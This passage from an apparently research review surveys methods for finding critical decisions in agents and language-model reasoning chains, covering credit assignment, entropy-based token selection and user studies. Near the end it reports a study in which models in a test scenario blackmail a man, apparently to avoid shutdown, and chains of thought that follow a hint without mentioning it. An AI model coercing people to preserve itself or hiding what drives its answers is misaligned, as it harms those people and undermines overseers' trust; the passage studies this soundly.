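Participants then received either texts or clips, and for each summary tried to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Readers of the texts and viewers of the clips did not differ significantly in how often they were right about any of the three agents ($p$ = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), though the readers were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent. *From Actions to Words*, the version published in 2026, describes the texts as performing "equally well or better" at this task. The 2025 figures don't show that the texts were better, and the lack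 of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two were equally good.

### Guarding against invented explanations

A language model can write a convincing account of something that never happened. As a precaution, Admoni and colleagues have the model write ten summaries. A second program then represents each summary as a point in space, with similar texts close together. They find the centre of the ten points and keep the fifth-closest summary, as a compromise between vague texts near the centre and overly specific ones further out. This reduces the risk of picking an odd summary, but an error that appears in most of the ten will probably appear in the chosen one too.

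As the other precaution, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The researchers compared these with the model's, counting half a point for a partial match. On average, the model covered 81% of the students' points, and the students confirmed 82% of the model's. All six rejected the model's claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

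The example the researchers print in full contains errors too. It describes 70 episodes, but they recorded 50 for each agent; 70 was the maximum number of steps in an episode. It also states that the agent has to move closer to distant objects to detect them, but this agent could see every square in front of it. The instructions had asked the model to work out the agent's field of vision, which encouraged guessing.

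Reasons are harder to check than facts like these. The language model had no access to the policy's network or its Q-values, so any reason it gives is inferred from behaviour. The experts had only videos to judge those reasons by. Some participants nevertheless took the text as a description of the policy's internal workings. One wrote that it revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", and another that it explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. Reward bars are less fluent than text, but they come from the calculation that produced the action.

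The 2026 version also extends the method to Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, whose runs can be too long for the model to read at once. The model summarises a run in parts and then summarises those summaries, so a mistake in an early summary can carry over into the final text. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, a research outline by Admoni (2026), treats faithfulness as a goal in its own right and proposes using the agreement between explanations and decisions to measure and improve it.

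Other recent work on written explanations reports clearer benefits, on different tests. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises how several agents order their tasks and cooperate, and answers questions such as why an agent did not do something. In its user studies, people answered questions about the agents significantly better with these explanations. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, 2026) trains a language model to explain an agent's decisions in writing. Human and AI judges predicted the decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those of models trained in other ways. Predicting decisions is a more demanding test than saying which summary one prefers, but the comparison did not include clips.

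## Critical steps in language-model agents

When the agent is a language model, its runs are already in words, so people can read them directly. But the runs are long. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many current models write a chain of thought, often pages of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 such chains, which averaged 4,208 tokens or 144 sentences.

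For a language-model agent, the state is the text so far, the action is what the model writes next, and the policy gives the probability of each continuation. One decision can be a token, a sentence or a complete message, such as a search query. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train these models, a program checks the final answer, and the reward depends only on the result. Thousands of tokens then share one reward, much as all the paddle movements in a Pong rally share one point.

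Restarting a language-model agent partway through a run is easier than restarting an agent in most games. An investigator can cut the text off at any point and let the model continue from there. If the agent edits files or sends messages, the investigator also has to restore its surroundings to their state at that point. The model normally draws its tokens at random, so repeated continuations differ, and the investigator can compare them to see how much the result depends on what the model writes next.

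### Resampling a search agent's steps

The agents in *CARL* answer factual questions by searching for documents and reading them. To find out where Ruth Scurr's husband studied, for example, an agent first has to find out who he is and then look up his education. For each state $s$, the researchers had the model choose its next action several times and measured how much the final reward $R$ varied:

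$$C(s) = \operatorname{std}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[R(s,a)\right].$$

After the resampled action, the model always wrote the most probable token, so later random choices did not add to the variation.

The researchers measured 294 states from 70 questions. In more than half of the states, resampling the action had almost no effect on the reward. In about a tenth, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, this means the less common result came up in more than a fifth of samples. States in which the agent was about to search or open a page tended to score higher than those in which it was about to summarise or answer. The first few states also tended to score higher than later ones.

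These figures support the claim that few decisions matter, but the runs were short, with about four states per question. A tenth of the 294 states is 29, so more than half of the questions had no highly critical state. Some questions may have been so easy or so hard that no single action could change the result.

Like the probability-weighted variance in the Pong example, the measure misses decisions that the agent reliably gets right. If an agent always writes the right search query, the state scores zero, even if any other query would have failed.

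Resampling every state during training would be too slow, so CARL uses entropy as a substitute. Each action is a whole message with too many possible wordings to list, so CARL estimates entropy by sampling several messages and averaging their negative log-probability per token. High-criticality states had significantly higher entropy than low-criticality ones ($p = 0.002$, Cliff's delta = 0.42). If one state is picked at random from each group, the high-criticality state has the higher entropy about 71% of the time, ignoring ties. Part of this relationship is inevitable, because resampling can't change the result where the model almost always writes the same thing.

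### What CARL gained in training

GRPO, the standard alternative to CARL, gives every action in a run the same credit. CARL instead starts extra continuations from high-entropy states and credits each action with the resulting change in expected reward. It then updates the model only on states where it has tried at least two actions.

With a 4-billion-parameter model and runs of up to 32 actions, CARL raised the average F1 score, which measures how well the answer's words match the correct ones, from 57.4 to 59.2. It used 72% fewer actions for updates, but it had to generate about 23% more actions in the first place. Experiments with runs of up to ten actions separate the parts of the method:

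| Training method | Average F1 | Actions used for updates, per question |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0 | 80.9 |
| CARL | 58.4 | 32.0 |
| CARL, branching from random states | 56.2 | 30.1 |
| CARL, updating on all actions | 57.5 | 66.5 |
| CARL, one reward for the whole run | 52.9 | 45.5 |

Crediting actions separately had the largest effect. Choosing where to branch added 2.2 points, and branching at random did worse than GRPO, so the entropy score helps find useful states. Leaving out the other actions added only 0.9 points.

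### Separating an action from what follows it

A reward can vary for reasons unrelated to the current action. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, describe a test in which the user asks for something that requires a tool the agent doesn't yet have. In one group of runs, the model correctly declined to act every time, but because of later turns the reward was still 0 in some runs and 1 in others, with a standard deviation of 0.477. CARL largely avoids this problem by fixing the rest of the run, but it then scores each action on a single continuation.

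Chen and colleagues instead sample several actions and several continuations of each. If $x$ is the text so far, $z$ is a reward the researchers define for this step, and $Q(x,a)$ is the average of $z$ after action $a$, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(z \mid x) = \operatorname{Var}_a\left[Q(x,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_a\left[\operatorname{Var}(z \mid x,a)\right].$$

Suppose the model chooses each of two actions half the time, and half of the runs succeed. If one action always succeeds and the other always fails, the total variance of 0.25 is all in the first term. If both actions succeed half the time, the variance is all in the second term, and the choice doesn't affect the chance of success. The first term is the variance that Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi used for game agents, except that it weights each action by the policy's probability of choosing it.

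Chen and colleagues call a type of situation critical only if it meets three conditions:

- The step's reward captures the whole effect of the action on final success.
- Some action does better on average than a reference policy.
- The actions that the model actually tries differ in their average reward.

The researchers tested the method on Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model, in two kinds of task. Either a tool or a necessary detail from the user was missing until a later turn. The method had to choose between the response before the missing item arrived and the response after it. The researchers then trained each response separately to see which choice was better.

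| Task and trained response | Variance due to the action | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool, after it arrives (selected) | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Missing tool, before it arrives | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Missing detail, before it arrives (selected) | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Missing detail, after it arrives | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

The selected response was the better one to train in both tasks. But random choice would be right in both a quarter of the time, and the smaller gain was fewer than eight of the 200 test items. The researchers also specified the two candidate responses in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find critical steps in a long, unfamiliar run. For another model, Nemotron, they trained the response before the missing tool arrived, and accuracy rose by 4.4 points. The best step to train may therefore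 depend on the model as well as the task.

Like CARL's measure, the third condition excludes steps that the agent always gets right, so the definition suits training better than explanation.

### High-entropy tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, applied the idea to single tokens. They had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solve problems from the AIME mathematics competition and measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities at more than a million positions. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half the positions and above 0.672 at a fifth. Words such as "however", "since" and "suppose" often had high entropy, while word endings and parts of formulas had low entropy. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens "forks" because they often determine where the reasoning goes next. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports the same pattern.

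Wang and colleagues then trained models of three sizes, updating them either on all tokens or only on the fifth with the highest entropy. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size (parameters) | All tokens | Highest-entropy 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the smallest model only on the other 80% of tokens made it much worse. This is good evidence that high-entropy tokens provide much of the useful training signal, at least in these models. A Llama model also improved, but the researchers considered that result less convincing because the model performed poorly either way.

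The finding that a fifth of the tokens is enough is weaker evidence for selecting tokens by entropy than it seems, because a random fifth can do almost as well. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a random fifth of the tokens, and it reached 97.8% of the score from training on all of them. In another set-up, the average scores were 34.39 with all tokens, 34.35 with the high-entropy fifth and 33.70 with a random fifth, differences within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues had also found little benefit at this size, and the comparison doesn't cover the larger models in which they found the biggest gains. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) suggests that selecting by entropy may also make training unstable by putting too much weight on improbable tokens, which high-entropy positions often produce.

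A high-entropy token need not be a fork in the reasoning, either. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus" before the same equation, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is above Wang and colleagues' threshold. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about content:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{\mathcal{S}} + (1-s)\,H^{\mathcal{C}}.$$

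Here $s$ is the probability that the next token is a connective or formatting, and $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of that yes-or-no choice. $H^{\mathcal{S}}$ is the entropy among connectives and formatting tokens, and $H^{\mathcal{C}}$ is the entropy among all other tokens. In models given extra mathematical training or trained to imitate a reasoning model, connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the highest-entropy fifth of tokens. Some of these choices do matter, since in one model, knowing which connective came first reduced the uncertainty about the next content token by 0.81 nats.

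Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested entropy-based selection by deleting parts of finished chains of thought and asking six models to answer from what remained. Keeping the highest-entropy or lowest-entropy sentences gave no significant advantage over keeping random ones. The researchers conclude that the information needed for the answer is spread across the whole chain.

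This weakens the case for using entropy to shorten a chain, but some steps may still have been critical when the model wrote them. Later sentences may repeat the result of a decision, so that deleting the decision does no harm. Papamichalis and Ruane found that a quarter to a half of the accuracy of shortened chains came from copies of the answer in the remaining text.

Another approach is to look for the tokens that reinforcement learning changed. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares models before and after training on the same text. The probabilities barely differed at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe and more than 98% with another. During generation, replacing a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices was enough to recover the gains from training, and replacing a small fraction of the trained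 model's tokens with the original's choices was enough to erase them.

This resembles the test with pruned policies, with the original model as the default. It is strong evidence that a small share of choices accounts for what training added. But the original model can already write fluent text and do much of the mathematics, so the test misses necessary choices that both models make correctly. With the less restrictive recipe, training also changed some low-entropy tokens, where the original model's probabilities strongly favored one choice.

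### Sentences that steer a chain of reasoning

Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences as their unit of analysis because a sentence often corresponds to one step of reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. From 1,000 mathematics problems, they selected ten hard ones that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning chain for each.

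To score sentence $S_i$, they cut the chain off just before it and generated 100 continuations. They kept those whose next sentence, $T_i$, had a different meaning, and compared the final answers with those from continuations that kept the original sentence:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\right].$$

$A'$ is the final answer after a replacement, $A$ is the final answer with the sentence kept, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions. A chain of average length requires about 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens if each continuation is half as long as the full chain.

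Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important on average than those that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits and the other four 6s need four each. The model was heading for 20 because it counted four binary digits for all five. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer rose sharply. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, misses this turning point because the model has not yet done the calculation.

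The selection of problems makes such turning points easier to find, because if a model solves a problem every time, replacing a sentence rarely changes the answer and no sentence looks important. The researchers also compared these scores with two measures based on attention, the mechanism by which the network uses earlier text. The correlations were weak, at about 0.2, so different methods may highlight different sentences in the same chain.

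A model can also make up for a replaced sentence by writing something similar later, just as an agent that misses one key can pick up another. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back. They studied four models in a test scenario where the models sometimes blackmail a man, apparently to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether the models blackmailed him, while sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

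The result for self-preservation is evidence against taking a model's stated reasons at face value. The result for plans is less surprising, because the model is unlikely to threaten Kyle in a run where it never writes anything like a plan to do so.

Macar and colleagues also found a case with no single critical step. They gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer parts of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The share of continuations that gave the wrong answer usually rose gradually. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider a step, and a list of the most important sentences would not reveal this.

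### What people understand from reading a run

The training results don't show that critical steps help people understand an agent. Such help might be useful because people are poor at finding influential steps unaided. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people chains of thought for simple mathematics problems. In each of 50 questions, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences was the one whose removal would change a given later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer over a question didn't help.

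The test measured a sentence's influence on a later step, which is narrower than its importance for the final answer. In one example, the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" influences a step where the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres long. Removing the sentence changes what the model writes next, but probably not its answer to such an easy problem. People might therefore do better at finding the steps that determine the result, a task Levy and colleagues did not give them.

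Bogdan and colleagues published an interactive tool that draws a chain of thought as a graph and shows the important sentences as larger circles. They did not test whether the tool helps people predict what a model will do or find its mistakes.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface for agents that may run for hours or days, but with only eight people. Each participant answered questions about two recorded runs, one shown in AgentGUI and the other in an existing viewer. The questions covered what the agent did, how it spent its time, which files it produced, which commands it ran and what went wrong.

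Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, compared with 145 with the existing viewer ($p = 0.023$), and 93% of their answers were correct, compared with 80% ($p = 0.031$). One participant's score of 50% with the existing viewer accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. AgentGUI showed the whole run on a timeline, with different kinds of activity marked, and did not select steps by importance. The study therefore shows that better organisation helps people find facts in a long run, but it doesn't test whether showing them the critical steps would help.
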